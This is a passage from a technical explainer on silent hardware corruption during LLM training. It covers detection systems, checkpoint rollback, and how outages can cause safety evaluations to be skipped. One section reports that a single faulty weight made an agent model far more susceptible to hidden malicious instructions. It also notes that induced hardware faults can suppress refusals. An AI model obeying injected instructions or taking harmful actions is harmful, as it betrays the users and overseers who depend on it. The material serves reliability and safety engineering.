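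The fine-tuning tests support this reading, with one exception. The researchers trained Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most models trained on faulty machines scored about as well as those trained on healthy ones. For these models, the faulty machine also changed answers no more often than reordering the training data on a healthy machine did.

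On one of the sets, CosmosQA, the loss spiked on nodes 4, 6 and 7. The models on nodes 4 and 7 recovered and scored 90.3%, against 90.8% on healthy hardware. On node 6 the spike came near the end of training, when too few steps remained for the model to recover. The finished model scored zero, which is worse than guessing, so it had presumably stopped giving usable answers. Node 6 still produced normal models on the mathematics and OpenbookQA question sets.

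These tests exaggerate some risks and understate others. Each model trained entirely on one faulty machine, whereas a large run would average that machine's gradient with those from many healthy machines. If one replica in 100 had 5% noise in its gradient, the average would have only about 0.05%, assuming gradients of similar size. But averaging gives little protection against extreme values. In the backward pass, node 9 produced errors trillions of times the size of the correct numbers. The pre-training runs were also short and showed no loss spikes, which Ma and colleagues suspect might appear in longer runs or larger models.

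Measuring the errors also changed how often they occurred. Node 14 rarely made an error when the researchers checked every block, but its gradient was wrong at every step when they checked only once per step. They think the extra checking left the chips less busy and therefore less likely to make errors.

### Faults made on purpose

Faulty chips are scarce and unpredictable, so other researchers create errors deliberately to control where and when they occur. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao flipped chosen bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications on a single GPU. In a model with 60 million weights, only flips in the exponent measurably affected the loss. Flips in the higher exponent bits often produced NaN.

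The backward pass was much more sensitive to faults than the forward pass. The gradient norm was normally about 2, but backward faults raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and sometimes to infinity. Forward faults briefly disturbed the loss and, in one operation, produced enormous attention scores. In every run with faults, the weights moved away from those of the fault-free run, whether or not the loss had changed.

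The loss depended heavily on how often faults occurred. After 1,000 steps, it was 4.30 without faults, 4.30 with faults in one step out of 1,000, 4.33 with faults in one out of 100, and 4.77 with faults in one out of ten. With a fault at every step, it was 7.38, because the model never had a clean step in which to recover.

The researchers then trained three models for 10,000 steps, using the kinds of fault that had done the most harm. A fault began about once every 100 steps and lasted between one and five:

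| Model size (weights) | Loss without faults | Loss with faults |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 |

On average, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. That is a small loss for one fault, comparable to an ordinary restart, but the team gets no sign that it has happened.

Gradient clipping, a standard safeguard, prevented most of the severe damage. When the gradient's overall size ‖*g*‖ exceeds a threshold τ, the software multiplies the whole gradient by τ/‖*g*‖. Altenbernd and colleagues found that if a fault makes ‖*g*‖ infinite, this factor becomes zero and the whole gradient disappears. The step's data is wasted, and Adam updates every weight using only its running averages of earlier gradients. In a large run, one bad chip could waste a step on all replicas this way, though the researchers tested only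 a single GPU. Turning clipping off was worse. A huge gradient could make *v*, Adam's running average of squared gradients, infinite. Later steps multiply *v* by a fraction, which leaves it infinite, so the affected weights stopped learning.

Xia and colleagues compared the parts of a layer by corrupting the output of one component at a time. They corrupted 100,000 numbers in that output, in 1% of steps, in two models with 135 million and 124 million weights. In attention, each token produces a query, a key and a value. How much a token draws on each earlier token depends on how well its query matches that token's key, and the earlier token's value is the information it takes.

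Errors in values and in feed-forward layers made the loss jump, but later steps largely repaired the damage. Errors in queries and keys barely moved the loss at the time, yet left it furthest from the fault-free result at the end. This is because attention converts match scores between queries and keys into shares that add up to 1, so a wrong score can misdirect attention but can't produce a huge output. The model then learns from the misdirected attention without any obvious sign of trouble. Which component an error hit mattered much less in the backward pass. Small gradients are vulnerable in every component because more of their exponent bits are 0, so a flip is more likely to enlarge them.

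The "lasting" damage could be quite small, and it might fade in a full-length run. Xia and colleagues counted a final difference in loss as significant if it exceeded the largest gap between repeated fault-free runs, which was less than 0.0005, and they measured it after only 800 to 950 steps of further training. Their heavier tests caused clear harm. In a model with a billion weights and a fault at almost every step, ten wrong numbers per fault raised the final loss by 0.017, and 100,000 made training fail completely.

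### How real faults differ

ByteDance has published two studies of naturally occurring hardware faults. For one, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked calculations during 35 million GPU-hours of the company's training and found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 GPUs. Only three caused a visible training failure. The overall rate is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, which would mean about one every five days on a cluster the size of Llama 3's.

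Xia and colleagues modelled transient errors in random places. Lei and colleagues found permanent defects that recurred on the same GPU, after anything from seconds to days. The errors still appeared unpredictably. When the team trained a small model 50 times under identical settings on one faulty GPU, only one run went wrong. On another GPU, the wrong results came from a single matrix unit and sat at regular intervals across the output, mostly in groups of four. A defect like that could repeatedly push the same weights in the wrong direction, whereas random errors would partly cancel out. This is an inference from the pattern, as neither ByteDance study tested it.

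The artificial faults also differ from many real ones in the type of calculation they affect. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults only into 16-bit matrix multiplications, which take up much of the computing time. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs, and only about 17% first showed errors in matrix multiplication. They tested four of those GPUs in detail, and all four multiplied 16-bit matrices correctly but failed at higher precision. Lei and colleagues did find 16-bit matrix faults, so the artificial faults are realistic for some chips but not for most of ByteDance's.

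Real errors also vary widely in frequency. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had raised an alarm, some GPUs failed every time and others once in 100 million attempts. The injection studies show how an error can travel through training, but they use deliberately high fault rates, so they are of little use for estimating the harm to expect in a normal run.

### Two cases from production

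Meta found corruption in a model with 2 trillion weights, where 32 consecutive weights had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. All 32 belonged to one expert in one layer. Salpekar and colleagues used the weights' position to trace them to the server that held them, then confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Such investigations took them several hours to several days.

A wrong gradient is an unlikely cause of such a jump, because Adam would have limited its effect to a few multiples of the learning rate, which is normally far below 1. The fault more likely corrupted the weights themselves or the arithmetic of the update. Only tokens routed to that expert would have passed through the damaged weights, so the damage could have affected only some of the model's text.

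In ByteDance's case, the evidence was a loss spike that did not recur consistently. Engineers ran the same training ten times from one checkpoint. The first two runs spiked, the next two were clean, and runs 5, 6, 8 and 9 spiked at completely different steps. A software bug would usually cause a failure at the same point each time. They suspected hardware, so they stopped the job and took the affected machines offline to look for a defective GPU.

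Silent errors can also crash a run. In another ByteDance job, a wrong result in the code that assigns tokens to experts left two arrays with mismatched sizes. The program crashed later, at a line of code that was correct. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug in such cases. A crash does at least stop the run before it trains on the wrong numbers for long.

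### Why a normal loss curve proves little

Zheng and colleagues tested how well corruption can be detected from the loss. They randomly changed 10% of the values in a training run, by 1% in one test and by 10% in another, which is far more interference than a single faulty chip would usually cause. The loss differed from that of an undisturbed run by less than 0.1, or under 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on.

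Silent faults can be hard to see in the loss, partly because it is an average over millions of tokens. If a fault raises the loss by 5 on one token in 10,000, which is a drastic failure on those tokens, the average rises by only 0.0005. By comparison, changing the network layout in ByteDance's tests moved the loss by up to about 0.01 without any fault.

Further training can also hide the damage from a hardware error. Each update reduces the loss from wherever the weights are now, so the loss can return to its old level with quite different weights. The model may have recovered, as most of Ma and colleagues' fine-tuned models suggest, but the loss curve would look the same if it had recovered on common text and was still damaged on something rare.

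The loss also changes late. When Zheng and colleagues recorded intermediate values on faulty GPUs, the first wrong value appeared well before the loss changed. Any checkpoint saved in between is polluted, even though the loss curve up to that point looks normal. A training team therefore can't assume that the last checkpoint before a loss spike is clean.

### Whether an outage makes silent errors likelier

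Neither Ma and colleagues nor the two ByteDance teams compared error rates before and after a power loss. The case for a link between power loss and silent errors is indirect, and it is stronger for what people do after an outage than for the outage itself.

Electrical stress seems to wear out GPUs. Of the defects that Zheng and colleagues tracked, only a quarter appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared around a year after. The manufacturer's analysis pointed to electrical stress from repeated heavy computation, which gradually changes the circuits' resistance. This evidence concerns months of heavy use and does not show that one abrupt loss of power has the same effect.

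Hardware errors may be more likely when a training run starts. On two of Ma and colleagues' 15 machines, errors peaked in the first few steps of training, probably because the system was under heavier load while it initialised the run. Every restart repeats those conditions, and a restart after a large outage repeats them on every machine at once. But both machines were already defective, so starting the run may only have exposed existing faults.

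Replacing hardware in a hurry is a more convincing danger. Lei and colleagues studied eight faulty machines that had all passed strict tests before joining the training cluster. The manufacturer's thorough diagnostics, which take hours, caught only two. These faults were harder to detect than most because the earlier tests had already removed the easy cases. A team that shortens its tests to get thousands of replacements running would let through more defective chips, though even careful testing would miss some.

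A reboot can hide a fault. Lei and colleagues rebooted a GPU that diagnostics had flagged for a memory defect, and it then passed every test. A month later the corruption returned and the diagnostics reported the same defect. This was only one GPU, but a power cut reboots every machine, so passing a test straight afterwards is weak evidence that a previously suspect machine has recovered. It would be sensible to keep such machines out of the run until they have passed longer tests, even if they pass the first one.

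### Refusals, honesty and other safety behaviour

The training experiments by Ma, Altenbernd, Xia and their colleagues measured loss, weights and performance on ordinary tasks. They did not test whether corruption changed what a model refuses to do, how honest it is or whether it acts harmfully. Some evidence on these questions comes from studies of faults in finished models.

In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in models that were solving mathematics and programming problems. At low error rates, when the models failed, they usually wrote fluent text with faulty reasoning. At high rates, they produced meaningless strings of tokens. Fluent mistakes make a model less reliable, but they are not dishonesty, and the researchers did not test honesty or refusals.

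Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, looked at safety more directly. They flipped two random bits in one weight and left the error in place while the model worked through a task as an agent, using tools and making decisions. One set of tests placed the model in situations where it could choose a harmful action:

| Model | Harmful actions without a fault | Harmful actions with a fault |
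|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 5.6% | 4.5% |

The rate of harmful actions rose in one model and fell slightly in the other two. The first model's percentages are consistent with 18 harmful actions in 54 clean runs and 38 in 90 faulty ones. If those are the counts, a gap this wide would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effect of faults from ordinary variation. The table is not good evidence that random faults generally make models more harmful.

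The researchers also tested whether the agents would obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading. Averaged over many random faults, these attacks succeeded about as often as they did without faults. The researchers then picked one fault that had led to a successful attack and repeated all the tests with it. In that damaged model, a version of Qwen3.6-27B, attacks succeeded 43% of the time, up from 31%, and in a group of office-messaging tasks 92% of the time, up from 57%. The model succeeded at 58% of its proper tasks, compared with 56% without the fault.

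The team selected this fault for its bad effect, so it is an example of what can happen rather than what usually does. One wrong weight out of 27 billion made the model much easier to attack while its ordinary performance looked fine, so a test of general ability would have missed the damage. *FATCAT* (2026) reports that attackers can also suppress a model's refusals by deliberately inducing hardware faults.

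These results don't transfer directly to training, because a wrong weight stays wrong in a finished model but further training may correct it or adapt the other weights to it. The results apply most closely to corruption in the last steps before the final checkpoint, when, as on Ma and colleagues' node 6, little training remains to repair the damage.

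## Finding faulty chips and deciding how far to roll back

A defective GPU can keep corrupting a run, with few outward signs, until someone removes it. When Zheng and colleagues compared defective GPUs with healthy ones, clock speeds and temperatures looked normal, and the error counts from the memory's error-correcting codes were unrelated to the corruption. Only the results of the calculations were wrong, so engineers have to check the arithmetic itself. They can run test problems outside the training run, use checks that take little compute while the model trains, or repeat training steps and compare the results. Once they find the GPU, they also have to work out which checkpoints it had already corrupted.

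### Testing chips outside the run

In offline tests, engineers take a GPU out of training and run calculations with known answers on it. At ByteDance, such tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. NVIDIA's diagnostics found 30% of them, and GPU-Burn, a widely used stress program, found 20%. PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose a fault, found 37.5%.

The manufacturer's diagnostics caught only two of the eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues studied. Yet Wan and colleagues had earlier put the recall of NVIDIA's tool (the share of faulty GPUs it flags) at 70%. Bad luck probably doesn't explain the gap, because a test with 70% recall would catch two or fewer of eight faulty machines only about 1% of the time.

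The likely reason is that those eight machines had already passed earlier tests. Suppose 100 GPUs are faulty and a test detects 70 of them. The other 30 join the cluster, and repeating the test will detect few of them, because they are the ones it tends to miss. Its recall can therefore be 70% on unscreened GPUs and far lower on GPUs that have already passed. All these percentages also exclude faulty GPUs that nobody has ever found.

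Many faults appear only with particular operations and numbers. Lei and colleagues rescaled the inputs to a matrix multiplication that sometimes failed on one GPU, and found that the errors occurred only within certain ranges of values. They also ran the original multiplication 920,000 times. Where the correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰, the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

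Rare faults take very long tests to find. If a defect shows up in a fraction *p* of attempts, a test needs about 3/*p* attempts for a 95% chance of detecting it. That is 300 attempts when *p* is 1%, but 300 million for the rarest defects at ByteDance.

A test that resembles training is more likely to find a faulty chip. If the loss becomes NaN and the standard diagnostics find nothing, ByteRobust gives every machine the same small model, weights and input, runs one training step, and compares the outputs bit for bit. One step is still a short test. Diagnostics can also cause problems. Wan and colleagues traced one slowdown to NVIDIA's diagnostic tool, which had removed a limit on the GPUs' clock frequency.

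### Checking the arithmetic while the model trains

AEGIS, the system that Lei and colleagues built, checks calculations during training itself. For matrix multiplication it relies on an identity:

(*AB*)**1** = *A*(*B***1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows, so the identity gives two routes to the same row totals.

Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

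- Multiplying first gives *AB* the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93.
- Adding first reduces *B* to 11 and 15. Multiplying *A* by these gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

If a faulty GPU computed 54 instead of 50, the row total from the full product would be 97, while the shortcut would still give 93. The shortcut takes less computation because multiplying *A* by a single column takes only *n*² multiplications, while multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and columns takes *n*³. Two errors in the same row could cancel out, but only if they were nearly equal in size and opposite in sign.

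In real training the two totals never agree exactly, because the GPU rounds its results, and rounding to BF16 is coarse enough to hide a real error. The GPU adds up the products in a more precise 32-bit format and rounds only at the end, so AEGIS computes its totals before that last rounding. Lei and colleagues tested this with artificial errors about as large as the usual gap between 32-bit totals. The 32-bit check caught 98% of them. A check on the rounded outputs caught none, and it caught every error only when the errors were roughly 10,000 times larger.

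Attention allows a different check, which compares the total gradient going in with the total coming out during the backward pass. Attention divides each token's incoming gradient among the tokens it drew on, in shares that add up to 1, so the two totals must be equal apart from rounding. They differ if an error makes the shares add up to something else. The check would miss queries or keys that were already wrong before attention began, because they would still produce shares that add up to 1.

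AEGIS also uses calculations that training already performs twice. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and recomputes them in the backward pass. AEGIS reduces each version to a short fingerprint and compares the two. Under deterministic settings the fingerprints must match exactly, so the comparison needs no tolerance. It also works for operations that have no convenient checksum. This method found 12 of the 18 incidents that AEGIS detected, partly because the team ran the checksum tests on only a sample of operations.

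A checksum mismatch suggests a fault but doesn't prove one, so AEGIS saves the row with the largest discrepancy and the inputs needed to recompute it. While the GPU is idle, waiting for another pipeline stage, AEGIS recomputes the row and compares the two results bit for bit. To limit the number of these checks, it raises its threshold after an alarm and lowers it after a period without alarms.

The recomputation appears to run on the same GPU, so a defect that gave the same wrong answer both times would go undetected. Lei and colleagues report that every incident they saw was intermittent. That may be partly because their method is best at finding intermittent faults.

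### What AEGIS found

AEGIS slowed production training by 0.86%. Checking every matrix multiplication would have cost about 2.35% on average.

It found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one detected incident about every 19 hours. Only three of the 18 were visible as failures, and incidents of that kind would occur about five days apart.

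The 19-hour figure is a rough guide for several reasons. It counts only incidents AEGIS detected, and some checks ran on only a sample. Incidents also fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second as the team removed bad GPUs. If the halves contained equal GPU-hours, the interval between incidents on 100,000 GPUs would have lengthened from about 13 hours to 35. Some GPUs caused more than one incident, so a new faulty GPU would turn up about every 27 hours. Another company's chips could fail more or less often.

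Other checks, including repeated runs of whole training jobs, revealed one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that AEGIS did not cover. AEGIS also issues weaker warnings when one GPU's checksum discrepancy is far larger than those of its counterparts. Of 21 such warnings, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults. Six came from a single GPU that remained suspicious for a month, although no offline test reproduced the problem.

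The two ByteDance studies disagree about whether memory faults cause silent corruption. Zheng and colleagues rule them out because error-correcting codes protect memory. Lei and colleagues found a stored number in which one bit had changed between the forward and backward passes, with no response from those codes. Such codes normally correct a single flipped bit, as *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* explains, so the protection itself had probably failed. Memory faults may be a rare cause, but this well-documented case shows that engineers cannot exclude them. The GPU that passed every test after a reboot and failed again a month later also had a memory defect, though this may be the same case.

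### Catching an error before the weights change

AEGIS reports an error after confirming it, by which time the weights may already have changed. A protection method from Xia and colleagues tries to act sooner. It has three parts, which follow from their finding that wrong queries and keys do lasting damage without much immediate sign:

- The GPU computes all queries and keys twice and compares fingerprints.
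- For other errors in the forward pass, the software measures how much selected layers change the overall size of the numbers passing through, and compares each GPU with its counterparts.
- The software applies a fixed loss scale of 2¹⁵, or 32,768, so gradients are larger during the backward pass. This protects the small gradients, which a flipped bit is most likely to inflate.

If either of the first two checks raises an alarm, the software discards the gradients and repeats the step before updating the weights, so no checkpoint is corrupted and the run doesn't need to roll back. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* also proposes repeating the latest step, but in response to an unusual update or gradient.

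In tests on models with 1 billion and 0.6 billion weights, the method kept the final loss within 0.001 of a fault-free run, even under faults that had made unprotected training fail. It slowed training by 1.65% on the larger model and 6.76% on the smaller one. The size comparison was the weakest part, catching 17 of 48 cases on the larger model and 7 of 48 on the smaller when a fault changed only ten numbers.

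Xia and colleagues used six GPUs and artificial, momentary faults, which they switched off when rerunning a step. ByteDance's faults were permanent defects, so a GPU that reran the step might make the same error again. A team using this method would still need to count each machine's alarms and remove those that raise alarms repeatedly.

### Making replay exact, and what that costs

If a run goes wrong and no online check has identified the cause, engineers can repeat the same steps on different groups of machines and compare the results. Deterministic replay makes the comparison exact, because the results from healthy machines must match bit for bit.

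ByteDance's engineers fix the order of additions, as described earlier. They also record the random seeds, turn off the automatic search for the fastest version of each operation, and rewrite operations whose result depends on which part of the GPU finishes first. They leave these settings on throughout production training. Switching them on only for the replay would make the GPUs run different operations from those that exposed the fault.

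Zheng and colleagues measured a negligible slowdown, but it may be larger elsewhere. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the deterministic version of FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for attention, processed up to 37.9% less data per second in the backward pass, because parts of the GPU had to wait their turn to add their results. If attention's backward pass normally took a tenth of each training step, the whole step would take up to about 6% longer.

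Reordering the work made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast. Even if the worst case sped up that much, attention's backward pass would still run at about four-fifths of its normal speed. The two results are compatible only if ByteDance's production training used a faster program or a more favourable configuration. Qiang and colleagues expect determinism to slow the other main operations only slightly, so a team can estimate its own slowdown mainly by timing attention.

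### Finding one machine among thousands

ByteRobust uses replay as a last resort, after diagnostics, a simple restart and undoing recent code changes have all failed. In 19 of ByteDance's largest jobs, only 1.23% of failures reached that stage. Replay locates the faulty hardware much as you would find a square on a grid by its row and column.

Take 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23:

1. ByteRobust splits them into six groups of four consecutive numbers and replays the job on every group. The group containing machines 12, 13, 14 and 15 gives a wrong result.
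2. It regroups the machines by their remainder after division by six and replays again. This time the faulty group contains machines 1, 7, 13 and 19.
3. Only machine 13 belongs to both groups, so ByteRobust removes it.

Two rounds are enough because four consecutive numbers have different remainders when divided by six, so any two groups from different rounds share at most one machine. The same holds for larger clusters, as long as the number of machines in each first-round group does not exceed the number of groups.

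The method assumes a single faulty machine, which Wan and colleagues say is typical. With two, the search can also flag healthy machines. If machines 13 and 20 were both faulty, it would flag 13, 14 and 20, but removing one healthy machine would do little harm. Intermittent faults are a bigger problem, because the error has to appear in both rounds. A fault with a 50% chance of appearing in each round would appear in both only 25% of the time.

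ByteRobust also removes some of the model's layers so that the replay fits on a small group. Zheng and colleagues avoid shrinking the model because a fault may depend on the exact operations and numbers of the original job. Their system, SDCHunter, works in two phases.

In the first phase, SDCHunter splits the cluster's replicas into two halves, which train on the same data from the same checkpoint. It compares fingerprints of the numbers that pass between pipeline stages. If the halves disagree and the comparison doesn't reveal which is wrong, SDCHunter uses a third copy on spare machines to find out. The replay takes fewer than 100 steps. SDCHunter then removes the suspicious group, and training resumes on the remaining machines within an hour.

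In the second phase, which runs away from the main job, SDCHunter replays the faulty step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, comparing every intermediate result. The first difference identifies the operation and the GPU, usually within another hour. Engineers then repeat the original calculation many times to confirm the defect.

The two phases keep the expensive checks away from most of the cluster. Zheng and colleagues measured the cost of checking at different levels of detail:

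| Where the software takes fingerprints | Extra time | Duration of a one-hour replay |
|---|---|---|
| Where GPUs exchange data | 4.3% | 63 minutes |
| After every layer | 36.6% | 82 minutes |
| After every operation on the GPU | 683.9% | 7 hours 50 minutes |

Detailed checking can also hide the fault. Two defective GPUs produced errors less often when the researchers monitored them closely, much as Ma and colleagues saw on node 14.

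SDCHunter had identified 40 defective GPUs at ByteDance by the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper. They report that it covered 100% of confirmed cases, but these appear to be mostly cases it had found itself, so the figure is a poor guide to what it misses. In a more informative test with artificial faults, it caught 91%, on average three steps after the fault. SDCHunter also starts only when something looks wrong, and most of the incidents that AEGIS found had no visible symptom, so they would not have triggered it.

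Exact comparison can also expose faulty software. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares two runs and finds the first model operation at which they differ. One ByteDance job on about a thousand GPUs had raised an alarm after more than 3,000 steps, and engineers spent five days on it without finding the cause. It was a timing bug in the code that updates the model's table of token representations. The faulty run first differed from a correct one at step 3,081, where the loss had changed by only 0.00001. Zhou and colleagues have used the system to diagnose 20 such production problems, and a separate online mode has detected more than 21 cases of silent data corruption.

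### How many checkpoints are polluted

Removing the faulty GPU protects the rest of the run but doesn't repair the checkpoints it has already polluted. The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more checkpoints it pollutes. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with artificial faults, watching the loss caught only 16% of faults, on average 127 steps late. If a run saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, a delay that long leaves at least one polluted checkpoint.

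If a defective GPU visibly disturbs the loss in a fraction *p* of steps, engineers wait 1/*p* steps on average for a sign of trouble. Smaller errors may enter the weights in the meantime. Zheng and colleagues estimate the consequences for different values of *p*. Their numbers of polluted checkpoints fit a save about every 1,000 steps, so the fourth column recalculates them for a save every 100:

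| Steps with a visible error | Average wait | Polluted checkpoints, Zheng and colleagues | Polluted checkpoints, saving every 100 steps | Computing needed to find the GPU by ordinary replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 step | at most 1 | at most 1 | 0.029% of a full run |
| 10% | 10 steps | at most 1 | at most 1 | 0.29% |
| 1% | 100 steps | about 1 | about 1 | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 steps | at least 1 | about 10 | 29% |
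| 0.01% | 10,000 steps | at least 10 | about 100 | 290% |

These are averages, and about one fault in 20 would stay hidden for more than 3/*p* steps, or 300 steps when *p* is 1%. For the rarest faults in the table, finding the GPU by ordinary replay would take as much computing as training the model almost three times. Removing every machine in a suspicious group, without proving which one was at fault, would take far less computing.

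Zheng and colleagues also estimate how much repeating the lost steps adds to a training run. The estimate rises from 0.011% of the run in the first row to 1.51% in the fourth. The last row also lists 1.51%, although it has ten times as many lost steps as the fourth. The earlier figures fit a run of about 100,000 steps, so repeating 10,000 steps should add about 10%.

### Choosing where to restart

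Suppose a training run saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, and engineers stop it at step 12,340 after a loss spike. They replay the run and find that the first wrong number appeared at step 11,870. The five checkpoints from 11,900 to 12,300 are corrupted, so the run has to resume from 11,800. Repeating 540 steps at 20 seconds each takes three hours, or 300,000 GPU-hours on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

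Often nobody knows when the first error occurred. SDCHunter resumes from the "latest verified checkpoint", and verifying a checkpoint takes more than checking that its files are intact. Engineers can load the checkpoint from step 11,800, train to step 11,900 on different machines, and compare the result with the stored copy. A match shows that no error entered between those steps, but the checkpoint at 11,800 may already have contained an error that healthy machines would carry forward. The chain of matches therefore has to start from a checkpoint that the team already trusts.

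Replaying the whole chain on the full cluster takes as long as rolling back, and it produces the clean model along the way. In that case the team may as well roll back first and compare afterwards. Checking the intervals side by side on spare machines is quicker, if there are any. (Outside auditors could use the same kind of replay to check a company's account of its run.)

Online detection shortens the search. When AEGIS confirms an error, it can return the run to the previous checkpoint, which is usually sensible. But the same GPU may have made earlier errors in calculations that AEGIS did not sample. Going back one more checkpoint would give some protection against those errors and lose another 100 steps.

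Rolling back is not always worthwhile. In the earlier fault tests on small models, a typical damaging fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps, far fewer than the 540 in this example. If replay shows one small error early in a long run, the team could reasonably remove the GPU, record the incident and continue training. The case for rolling back is much stronger if the error changed the weights directly, recurred over many steps, or came near the end of training, when the model has little time to recover. Nobody has measured whether such errors affect safety behaviour during training, which is another reason to roll back when skipping it would save little.

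The team can make this choice only if it still has a clean checkpoint. If automatic clean-up keeps only the last three saves, none will be more than 300 steps old, and a fault that causes a visible error in only 0.1% of steps could easily corrupt all three before anyone notices. For the model with 405 billion weights, whose checkpoints are about 4.9 terabytes each, keeping every save from the last 10,000 steps would take 490 terabytes. Keeping all ten from the last 1,000 steps, and one per 1,000 steps before that, would take about 93 terabytes, but rolling back to an older checkpoint might then mean repeating up to 900 extra steps, or five hours of training.

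## Keeping safety evaluations from being missed after an outage

If a team rolls a run back from step 12,340 to step 11,800, any safety evaluation results from step 12,000 apply to a version of the model that the team has discarded. If an evaluation of that version was still waiting for machines, it may never start.

None of the company accounts discussed here describes a safety evaluation that was missed because of lost hardware. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a skipped check may leave no error message. The closest documented case is the ByteDance job that hung during a test of general ability. Wan and colleagues do not mention whether the interrupted evaluation ran again. The failures below are possibilities unless a documented case is named.

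### What sets off an evaluation

An evaluation can start at a set point in the run, at a set time, or in response to an event. An outage can upset each of these triggers in a different way:

| Trigger | Example | What an outage can do |
|---|---|---|
| Step count | Test the model at step 40,120 | The run passes the step twice, or resumes just after it |
| Compute used | Test after a sixfold increase in compute | The counter includes work that a rollback discarded, or loses work that still counts |
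| Elapsed time | Test every four weeks | The test falls due while the scheduling software is down |
| Capability jump | Test when a quick benchmark rises sharply | The quick benchmark does not run, so nobody sees the jump |
| Planned release | Test before the public gets access | The release date stays fixed while the time for testing shrinks |

The sixfold figure comes from the first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, which set a goal of evaluating models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under a compute rule like that, a run planned to use ten times as much compute as the last model tested would need only one evaluation before it finished, about 60% of the way through. If an outage made the team miss that evaluation, no other would be due before the run ended.

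An evaluation with a time-based trigger can be missed if a power cut keeps the machine off at the scheduled time. Cron, the standard scheduling program on Unix-like systems, does not start missed jobs later, so administrators use a companion program, anacron, to catch up on them.

The safety evaluation before a release is the least likely to be missed, because whoever wants to release the model has to ask for permission. Evaluations during a run are easier to miss, because training continues by default without anyone having to approve it.

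### What the current rules require

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains some of the most detailed public rules on when to evaluate advanced AI models. Companies that sign the code agree to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose and justify. These can depend on time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, or what tools it can use. The companies also agree to complete a full risk assessment before they put the model on the market.

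The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the law behind it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce that law from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

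The companies' own frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and who will use it:

- **Anthropic.** Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, lists capability thresholds, such as a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It relies on published Risk Reports, and Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary of version 3.0, a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report requires a published discussion of how this changes the risks.
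- **OpenAI.** Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August.
- **Google DeepMind.** The September 2025 version of its framework calls for a review of the safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before an external launch if the model has reached a critical capability level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it extends this to large-scale internal use.

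OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before "continuing" any frontier reinforcement learning run. Read literally, that could include every automatic restart after a hardware failure. A more practical reading is that a restart may go ahead if the documentation still covers the model and the conditions of the run, which software could check in seconds.

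Rules for the middle of a training run are still looser than those for a release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets EU and Californian requirements, applies its risk assessments to models deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. An unfinished checkpoint that nobody uses would usually not be covered. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve developers, found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether the companies had kept them. The median framework scored about 18% on the study's scale.

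If a trigger is vague, it may be impossible to establish that an evaluation was missed. A company can avoid this by writing down each trigger as a number or a dated event before the run begins. Companies that sign the code have another reason to do this, because they agree to review whether they have followed their own frameworks, including any lapses and the reasons for them. A missed trigger would belong in that review.

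### A constructed example: the evaluation at step 40,120

This example is invented, but the events in it are ordinary. A run saves a durable checkpoint every 100 steps, and each step takes 20 seconds. A six-hour safety evaluation is due at step 40,120.

1. At step 40,120, the scheduler copies the weights to evaluation machines in the same building. It marks the evaluation as "launched" in a database at another site.
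2. At step 40,150, ten minutes later, a fire destroys the building. The evaluation ends without a result, and its copy of the weights is lost.
3. The team restarts the run elsewhere from the durable checkpoint at step 40,100.
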